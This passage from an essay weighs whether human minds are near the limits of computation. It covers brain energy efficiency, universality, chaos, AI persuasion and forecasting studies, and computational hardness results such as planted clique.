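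Cannell thinks erasing a single bit is the wrong comparison, partly because a bit held with only the minimum energy would be unreliable. By the formula he uses, a bit held with energy E flips at random with probability e^(−E/kT), so at the minimum energy it would be wrong about half the time. Raising the energy to one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^−19 joules) cuts the error rate to less than one in 10^16.

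Cannell also points out that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, which is a more complex operation than flipping a bit. He estimates that the more precise synapses can distinguish about 256 levels, or 8 bits. Charged particles carry the signal, and the number that cross the synapse varies randomly, which limits precision. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of particles, so 256 levels need about 256², or 65,536, particles. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, one multiplication takes about 10^−15 joules.

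Cannell also estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes at least one watt. He puts the total length of the fibres at 10^9 metres, and assumes that they carry ten bits a second on average and that moving one bit one nanometre takes at least 10^−19 joules.

| Energy cost | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10^−21 | 1 |
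| Switching one bit reliably | 1.6 × 10^−19 | about 50 |
| One 8-bit multiplication at a synapse | 10^−15 | about 350,000 |
| Wiring, per synaptic event | 10^−14 | about 3.4 million |
| What a 20-watt brain spends per synaptic event | 2 × 10^−13 | about 67 million |

Each synaptic event may involve up to ten such operations, so Cannell's minimum for all the synapses is between 0.1 and 1 watt. His range for the wiring is the same, because less reliable signals take less energy. The upper figures add up to 2 watts, a tenth of what the brain uses, and he concludes that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a device of its size. But the lower figures add up to 0.2 watts, which would mean the brain uses 100 times the minimum.

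Cannell compares the brain with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. A GPU keeps a network's connection strengths in memory about 3 centimetres from where it does the arithmetic. By Cannell's figures, fetching as many connection strengths as a brain has would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A synapse stores the connection strength and does the multiplication in the same place, which avoids nearly all of that data movement.

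### Objections to the physics

The forum user DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), challenged each of Cannell's corrections. A well-designed device could recover most of the one electronvolt used to hold a bit, rather than lose it all as heat. Physics also doesn't require a computer to use many charged particles to multiply. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's synapse needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

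Cannell answered that such savings need reversible computers, and that almost nobody was working on them. Reversible computers recover the energy in their signals, while brains and ordinary chips turn it into heat. He accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", which is a much weaker claim because it depends on what engineers know how to build.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was sympathetic to Cannell at the time, then offered a prize for checking his work. In the announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he dismissed DaemonicSigil's reply as unconvincing because it relied on exotic machines. But several entrants disputed the wiring figure for ordinary wires. One of them, spxtr, calculated the heat lost in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, 0.906 watts turn to heat, and the cable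 can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. This comes to about 6 × 10^−17 joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10^−14 Cannell had given as the lower bound.

The cable is over two centimetres thick, too thick to wire a brain, but it still disproves the supposed law, which was meant to hold for any ordinary wire. Steven Byrnes, another entrant, thought the error lay in Cannell's picture of a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each copying its bit to the next and using the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. Byrnes pointed out that on a short wire in a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once, so no such copying takes place. By the time of *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that July, both of them and DaemonicSigil had won prizes, and the organiser had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position, though he still valued its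 treatment of design trade-offs.

The physicist David Wolpert had taken the opposite view from Cannell three years earlier, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). He noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expected it to be very far from the theoretical limit. Cannell's argument supports only the narrower claim that the brain is a good design for something built out of cells and kept at 37 °C. That claim is plausible, but it puts no firm limit on what other hardware could do.

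### Efficient hardware can run a poor algorithm

Even if Cannell's energy estimates had all been correct, they would not show that the brain uses efficient algorithms. A perfect chip would still waste nearly all of its energy if it sorted a million records by comparing every pair. *Brain Efficiency* lists software among the kinds of efficiency that matter, but says it does not directly address it. In a footnote, Cannell excludes the methods people use to discover new theories of physics and invent new deep-learning algorithms, which are the skills self-improvement would depend on. In another, he concedes that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

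One critic in the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post said that Cannell's physics argument, despite its loopholes, was at least an attempt to show that nothing could beat the brain by much. The critic saw no comparable argument about general reasoning. Cannell admitted that his case on software was "softer and less quantitative", but said that his record of predictions supported it.

He laid out the theory behind those predictions in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Cannell thinks that most of the brain is a single general learning system that roughly follows the rules of probability, that this system evolved several times, and that AI researchers had largely worked it out by the 1990s. Yudkowsky had instead described the brain as a mess of special-purpose mechanisms, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. On Cannell's view, intelligence depends mainly on how much computation goes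 into training. He describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, about three times larger and with a childhood about three times as long. Together with some minor adjustments, these differences gave it roughly ten times the training. As he expected, neural networks became far more capable as companies made them bigger.

Cannell also argues that cells copy DNA with close to the least possible energy, and that if evolution did so well there and with the brain's hardware, it probably did well with the brain's learning methods too. Artificial networks provide further evidence. When researchers train one on photographs, its early layers learn to detect edges much as the first visual area of the cortex does. Evolution and engineering are different kinds of search, so if both arrive at the same solution, there may not be a much better one.

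The searches were less independent than this suggests. Neural networks began as imitations of neurons, and the Montreal group tried rectifiers partly because they were closer to biology. Cannell answers that researchers also tried many other approaches, which did worse. Both searches also favoured methods that do many operations at once in few successive steps. Neurons are slow, so a person who recognises a face in a fifth of a second has time for only a few dozen steps from one group of neurons to the next. An algorithm that needed 10,000 quick steps in a row would be useless to a brain, even if it took little total work, and it would also run poorly on GPUs. Evolution therefore could not have found such an algorithm, and the people who built neural networks for GPUs may have had little reason to look for one.

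The likeness between people and chatbots is even weaker evidence. Cannell himself attributes it to training on human writing, which he says partly copies human minds, including their biases and their trouble with long multiplication. If so, chatbots would resemble people whether or not people reason well.

The success of scaling shows that one family of methods keeps improving with more computation, but it doesn't rule out a better family. Evolution also seems to have done better on old problems than on new ones. Yudkowsky contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the fuel for cells. ATP synthase may be close to perfectly efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. Evolution has had a few hundred million years to refine the brain's ability to see, and almost no time to refine its ability to do algebra.

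Cannell can also point out that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. He estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a lifetime. By his estimate, GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 50 times as much, and GPT-4 perhaps from 1,000 times as much. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains also learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI uses. These comparisons are good evidence that AI methods have a long way to go, but they don't show how far the brain is from the limit.

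### Universality

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that the brain is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory it could run any program a computer can run. He concludes that its only hardware limits are speed and memory, which people can extend with machines. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. His argument would therefore hold even if human brains were slow, wasteful and forgetful.

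Deutsch considered the view, held by the astronomer Martin Rees, that some ideas are beyond us in the way that quantum mechanics is beyond apes. He answered that any special piece of brain needed for such an idea would still be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it, and a person with the device could then have the idea. He also thinks that changing an ape's brain neuron by neuron could in principle give the ape a human intellect, though he considers the project immoral.

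Some forum writers reach a similar conclusion by arguing from language. A commenter in *How Smart Are Humans?* suggested that language makes a mind "cognitively complete", able to represent anything in the world and draw any inference about it. On this view, the only great step up is from minds that can't follow arbitrary instructions to minds that can. The commenter added that intelligence still varies because speed and memory do.

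That last point matters most for comparisons with AI. Deutsch makes a similar allowance in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, where he treats a computer as universal only if it has "enough time and memory". With unlimited memory, ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, could run any program that a modern data centre can, but it did only about 5,000 additions a second. A single AI chip now does around 10^15 simple operations a second, which makes it about 200 billion times faster.

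The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and producing one token takes roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions. A person doing these by hand, at one a second without sleep, would need about 11,000 years to produce the first token. They also might not understand the result, because it is possible to follow every step of a calculation without knowing what it is about.

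Mistakes add up as well. Someone who gets 999 steps in 1,000 right has about one chance in 22,000 of finishing 10,000 steps without an error. Checking each step would help, but it takes more time, which was already the problem. A single mistake can spoil a long argument in mathematics or programming, so two universal minds with different error rates could differ greatly in what they achieve in those fields.

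The LessWrong user alanf, who defends Deutsch, objects that a "universal explainer" is more than a Turing-complete machine. The objection is fair, since an ant's nervous system may be Turing-complete in some technical sense, but nobody can teach an ant to program. Deutsch means the ability to create new explanations, which he believes people either have or don't. Patel asked him whether the roughly one-fifth of American adults who struggle with basic reading tasks could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought they could if they acquired the right knowledge and culture, because a difference affecting so many people could not be due to defective brains. But if one person needs a decade to acquire that knowledge and culture and another needs a lifetime, the second may never contribute to physics, and a forecaster would want to account for that difference.

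A person who uses an AI system may well keep up with other AI systems, but much of the thinking then happens in the machine, so this doesn't show that the human brain can keep up unaided. Universality gives a reason to doubt that AI will have ideas no human could ever follow, even with unlimited help. It has no bearing on how many ideas AI will have first, or on whether anyone will have time to check them.

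### What limits neurons

There are good biological reasons why people can't simply grow better brains. A brain twice as long, wide and deep would have eight times the volume. At the brain's current energy use per gram, it would need 160 watts, more than a whole human body uses at rest. A baby's head already barely fits through the pelvis. Signals would also take twice as long to cross the larger brain unless its fibres carried them faster. Doubling the speed in insulated fibres means roughly doubling their diameter, which takes four times the volume and pushes everything further apart.

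Faster neurons would produce too much heat. Cannell puts the top firing rate of neurons at about 1,000 times a second and the top speed of their signals at 100 metres per second, both roughly a million times lower than the figures for computers. He thinks evolution kept neurons slow to save energy. He calculates that a 10-watt brain would need 10 kilowatts to run the same circuits 1,000 times faster and 10 megawatts to run them a million times faster, and blood could not carry that much heat away.

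For a fixed amount of power, a designer must also trade speed against memory. Cannell estimates that 10 watts can support either 10^14 bytes of slow memory, as in the brain, or 10^8 bytes that run at a billion cycles per second. A mind that has to learn from decades of experience needs the large memory, so the brain's design looks sensible. But a 10-watt limit makes sense only for an animal that has to find its own food. A computer can have both if its owner pays for enough chips and electricity.

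Commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* used the example of an artificial brain the size of a factory to make this point. They also repeated a comparison from an earlier discussion, that a bird may fly further per calorie than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries more people. Cannell replied that factories take time to build, and that in 2023 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, did not yet produce a million high-end GPUs a year. He said he was really arguing against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI on ordinary hardware rewrites its own code and quickly becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient.

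Large amounts of energy may be affordable long before anyone matches the brain's efficiency. A machine that drew 1,000 times as much power as a human brain would use 20 kilowatts. Its electricity would cost about $17,500 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than an AI researcher's salary, though the chips would cost extra.

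## The case that many tasks have a low ceiling for any mind

A machine with 1,000 times the power of a brain still couldn't predict a fair coin toss better than a child can. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) examines how many of the things people care about have the same limit. It considers a mind with unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics, because no lesser mind could do anything that this one can't.

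A task might leave little room to outperform humans for two reasons. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, which two careful adults will always draw. Or it may be so hard that no mind could do it well, which is what a low ceiling means here. We can easily recognise a task that people have mastered, but we can't tell from poor results alone whether the ceiling is low or people are simply bad at the task. We know the ceiling for predicting coin tosses because we understand coins, but nobody has calculated one for predicting elections.

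### Chaos as a limit on information

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present gives a useful forecast only for a limited time, even with the right equations and unlimited computation. Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who claimed in 1814 that an intelligence could calculate the entire future if it knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant.

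Suppose a forecast starts with an error e, the error doubles every T days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts T × log₂(E/e) days. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, so a millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days. Heninger and Johnson suspect this is why short-range weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly while the computing power used to make them has grown exponentially.

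Measurement can't improve forever either, since Heisenberg's uncertainty principle leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. An error as wide as an atom (10^−10 metres) has to grow by a factor of 10^16 to become as wide as a large weather system (1,000 kilometres). That takes about 53 doublings, or 106 days at two days per doubling. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so the true forecasting limit is much shorter. Heninger and Johnson say weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days, while Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15. Better methods might still make useful forecasts beyond the point where current ones fail.

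The limit that chaos places on prediction is information-theoretic, so more thinking can't overcome it, but it applies only to some questions. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but it's easy to predict that the month will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In some systems, the statistics also change unpredictably, which makes even averages hard to forecast.

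Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, although it is unclear how far this affects the whole brain. But controlling something doesn't always require predicting it far ahead. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Someone trying to change your mind can likewise wait for your objection, then answer it, and a political campaign only has to move the average voter.

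### The "normal technology" prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the low-ceiling argument about human affairs in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think we should measure power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much more power than their distant ancestors did, with nearly the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who are using it.

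That last claim is hard to test, because any improvement in AI also improves what people can do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human adds almost nothing and does best by deferring to the machine. They attribute this to speed and consider chess a misleading guide to other tasks, since few real tasks require long, fast calculations or quick reactions. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow system and people stay in charge of the whole operation.

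Their testable claim is that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions need to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

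Suppose an event has probability p given the available information, and a forecaster gives it probability f. The forecast's error is the squared difference between f and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this error is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is irreducible, so a better forecaster with the same information can reduce only the second. If p is 0.7 and f is 0.6, the average error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and a perfect forecaster would lower it by less than 5%.

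However, p depends on the information at hand. A poll that raises p from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts the irreducible error from 0.21 to about 0.05. By reading far more than a person can, an AI might therefore remove error that looked irreducible to the person.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then discussed the position by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

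| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, in which the AI did slightly better than its overall average.)

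The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, with prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After all this, they improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response time, its lead over the coached group disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims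 predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Under equal limits on words and time, the AI showed no sign of having a better method than a well-coached debater. This supports the view that people are near the computational limit for short written arguments, or at least that current AI is no nearer. But the fast AI exceeded the human level, which counts against a low ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor had identified speed as the main human limitation and expected it to be irrelevant in most areas, but it mattered a great deal in one of the two areas they picked.

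Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about self-interest, and people can change an opinion without giving anything up. The fourth experiment came a little closer to testing the prediction by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test that used a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is also far less serious than being persuaded to do something ruinous.

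The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

The human persuaders also lacked some of what the prediction allowed for. Each worked alone, could not paste in prepared text, and could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with a searchable file of arguments might close much of a gap that comes from typing speed. The prediction is therefore still untested as worded, though the main reason for believing it is weaker than it was in 2025. A direct test would require persuading volunteers to harm themselves, so better evidence may have to come from records of real fraud.

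### Political forecasting

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, told reporters that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The contest had hundreds of entrants, but the Hindustan Times noted that they were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The questions covered at most four months and ranged from data-centre laws to a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had not ruled out an AI beating a large field of individuals.

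The human standard is higher on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

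Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a stronger objection, that the superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and in earlier trials teams beat individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions include teams, so ForecastBench doesn't meet those conditions.

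The fairest test of the forecasting prediction compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The AI team had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. As of December 2026, the prediction has narrowly held in this test.

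If political forecasting has a low ceiling, AI should catch up with the best people and then stop improving. Two seasons with a gap close to zero fit that explanation, but they also fit an AI that is still improving and will overtake them. A few more seasons should separate the two explanations, provided that the human team doesn't come to depend on the same AI systems. One forecaster at the start-up Mantic already treats his firm's AI as another colleague.

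There are older reasons not to assume that the best people have reached the ceiling. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. Anyone who had studied only the ordinary forecasters might have concluded that nobody could predict events that reliably more than 60 days ahead. Robert de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, as he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

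Prediction market prices combine the views of everyone willing to bet, which makes them another possible ceiling, but they probably aren't the limit either. Dominus (2026) checked ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, human and AI, against the market prices they had been given. After correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten the price, as one would expect if prices already contained nearly everything knowable. But Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on American interest-rate decisions, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. The second case is weak evidence, because some of the thousands of traders will win spectacularly by luck.

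Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says AI equals or beats top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. The experts consulted for it thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Governments mostly need answers to conditional questions, which are hard to score because only one outcome of the condition ever happens.

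### How much of research this covers

Proofs and programs contain no noise, because a proof's validity follows from its axioms and rules, and a program's code determines whether it sorts a list correctly. A mathematician who can't find a proof that exists lacks time or a good method, not data. Chaos and irreducible error therefore give no reason to think that people are near the ceiling in mathematics, or in programming to an exact specification. Software projects also depend on what customers will want next year, which is as uncertain as any other forecast about people.

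Experiments contain noise. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 52%. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about seven percentage points, so no analysis of that trial, however clever, could reliably detect the drug's effect. Detecting it would take around 10,000 patients per group. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so ten times the precision requires 100 times as many patients.

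This ceiling applies to the data from one trial, though, and a better researcher can design a better trial. For instance, a fish oil trial that didn't separate the two kinds of Raynaud's patient would have needed many more people to find the same benefit. Choosing whom to study and what to measure takes intelligence, and noise in the results doesn't limit how well someone could make those choices.

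Narayanan and Kapoor add that some experiments are slow whoever designs them. Drugs and economic policies have to be tested on people, and societies won't let AI developers multiply such experiments at will. Research on AI is much less constrained. Training a small network takes minutes or hours, and a researcher can average out the noise by repeating the run from different random starting points. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat like this, so AI researchers face noisy evidence about the systems that matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the field has herded around popular ideas throughout its history and explored unfashionable ones too little, as when it sidelined neural networks for decades. They don't claim that it is near its ceiling.

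## What computational hardness says about human ability

Noise and missing data don't limit mathematical ability, but computational hardness might. Skalse's defence of human researchers depended on hardness, because he thought that finding the best explanation of a lot of data requires too much computation for any mind. If theorems about hardness imply that the limit is close to what people already achieve, better methods can't take AI much further.

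### The ideal reasoner

When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Kolmogorov complexity gives "simpler" an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops, on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, because a short program can print either. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it can do little better than contain the whole record.

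No program can compute the complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a 10,000-bit program could, you could build it into a second program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first whose complexity is over a million bits. The search might need another 1,000 bits, so the second program would be about 11,000 bits long. But it would have printed a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The obstacle in practice is that you may find a short program that prints your data while a shorter one is still running, and no general method can tell you whether the shorter one will ever finish.

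In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define an ideal way to predict. Roughly, each program that could have produced the data so far gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, and the prediction is the weighted average of the programs' next outputs. He later proved that this method needs little data. If the shortest description of the process behind the data is K bits long, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, even over an endless sequence. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is below 347.

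AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent. It considers every computable world it might be in, gives simpler worlds more weight, updates the weights as it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, use AIXI as the endpoint of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. The scale ranks agents by their average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, though a specialised program can beat it on a particular benchmark.

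This endpoint is an information-theoretic limit, because AIXI has unlimited computation. AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody can build it. A person could be enormously far from AIXI even if no machine with the same resources could do better. Genewein and colleagues say that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains. Hutter's computable version runs every program up to l bits long for up to t steps, so each decision takes around t × 2^l steps. Even if programs are limited to 100 bytes, 2^l is around 10^241.

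### The smallest circuit that fits the data

Defining "simplest" as the circuit with the fewest logic gates avoids the problem of programs that never stop, because a circuit always finishes. Skalse said in *How Smart Are Humans?* that finding the smallest circuit is still "at least exponentially difficult", depending on how one sets it up, but researchers have proved only weaker results.

The standard version is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. Given a complete table of outputs for all 2^n inputs of n bits, the task is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates produces the whole table. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) notes that the problem is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method exists for the problem, so a proof that there is none would also prove that P ≠ NP.

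Real data are incomplete, and more is known about incomplete tables. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding the smallest circuit that fits a partly filled table is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, if the reduction may use random choices. Rahul Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira had proved the same in 2020 for circuits with several outputs. These are the closest results to Skalse's claim, but they concern the worst case, and they imply that the problem takes more than polynomial time only if some problem in NP does.

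A claim of exponential difficulty needs a stronger assumption. The usual one was the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that 3SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each clause, takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe the algorithms OpenAI and Anthropic used to refute it. For a fixed clause length, both run in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, a million variables would give an exponent of about 967,000 instead of 1,000,000.

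Brunner and colleagues suggest falling back on a hypothesis from 1990, equivalent to saying that 3SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. They show that many hardness results still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. Results that rely on a logarithmic factor in the exponent don't carry over. Ilango's 2021 proof that small formulas, a restricted kind of circuit, are hard to find also assumed the hypothesis being replaced, so it now needs a different basis. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had publicly doubted that hypothesis for years, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

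Hardness proofs also have a gap in the cases where science is most likely to succeed, those with a short explanation. A function of 20 bits has a table of about a million one-bit entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. Writing down a circuit takes about 24 bits per gate (10 for each of two inputs and 4 for the operation), so at most around 2^24,000 tables have a circuit of 1,000 gates. Tables with such a short explanation are extremely rare. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) notes that if the allowed circuit size grows slowly enough compared with the complete table, then because of this rarity, deciding whether a table has a circuit that small cannot be NP-hard unless a whole hierarchy of complexity classes collapses into one level.

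Cryptography gives a separate reason to think that even these cases are hard. A good cipher with a short secret key can fill a table with bits that look random. A small circuit can compute this table, but almost certainly not a truly random one. Anyone who could quickly tell which tables have small circuits could distinguish the cipher's output from noise, which would break the cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, some data have a simple explanation that nobody can find efficiently. A scientist's data may still be much easier to explain than a cipher's output, because ciphers, unlike the laws of physics, are designed to hide their keys.

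### A hidden group among 10,000 points

In the well-studied planted clique problem, the information-theoretic and computational limits seem to be far apart. In an example with 10,000 points, a fair coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Someone then secretly chooses a group of k points and links all of its members to each other. The task is to find the group.

Chance alone produces some fully linked groups. The expected number with k members is the number of ways to choose k points, multiplied by 2^(−k(k−1)/2). With 10,000 points, that is about 12 groups of 21, but only 0.0025 groups of 22 and about 10^−26 groups of 27. The usual rule for very large graphs puts the threshold at 2 log₂ n, or about 27 here. A group of that size is almost certainly the hidden one, so the data are sufficient to identify it.

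The obvious quick method is to look for points with unusually many links. An ordinary point has about 5,000 links, and chance typically shifts this by 50 either way. Belonging to a hidden group of 27 adds only about 13 links, too few to distinguish from chance variation. Belonging to a group of 100 adds about 50, which isn't enough to identify each member separately. But methods that analyse all the links together can find groups of about this size. In general, they need a group of around √n points.

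The constant in front of √n has been falling. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) credits a 2015 method with reaching 0.61√n, or 61 points in a graph of 10,000. The paper's own method reaches 0.33√n, or 33 points, in about the time it takes to multiply two matrices. The paper also lists slower methods that reach 0.076√n. These figures hold only as the graph grows without limit. In a graph of 10,000 points, 0.076√n would be a group of 8, far smaller than groups that arise by chance.

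With 10,000 points, an exhaustive search would take a few minutes at a billion billion steps per second. A program can build up groups one point at a time, adding only points linked to all the current members, and would go through about 2 × 10^20 fully linked groups of all sizes. With a million points, the same search would go through about 10^47 groups. A hidden group of 40 would be identifiable in principle at that size, but the fast methods would need a group of between about 330 and 1,000 members.

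Nobody has proved that a better method is impossible. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) report that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for groups much smaller than √n, and that impossibility proofs cover only restricted families of algorithms. They trust the conjecture enough to base an encryption scheme on it and a second assumption.

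This supports Skalse's point about hindsight. If 40 accounts among a million were linked in this way, an investigator who missed them would have no reason to be embarrassed, even though anyone could check the group in a minute once it was pointed out. But the example doesn't show that people are near the limit of what is computationally possible. A computer can find a group of 200 among 10,000 points in seconds, while a person would need about 290 days just to read the roughly 25 million links at one per second.

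### Gwern's reply to the complexity argument

The technologist Ramez Naam has used complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. He supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen objects that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent mind.

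Gwern then lays out the steps of the general argument and thinks each one is doubtful or false. The argument is that most important tasks are computationally hard, so anyone can solve only small cases. The best solver would therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain only slightly more from them, and end up only slightly better off in the long run.

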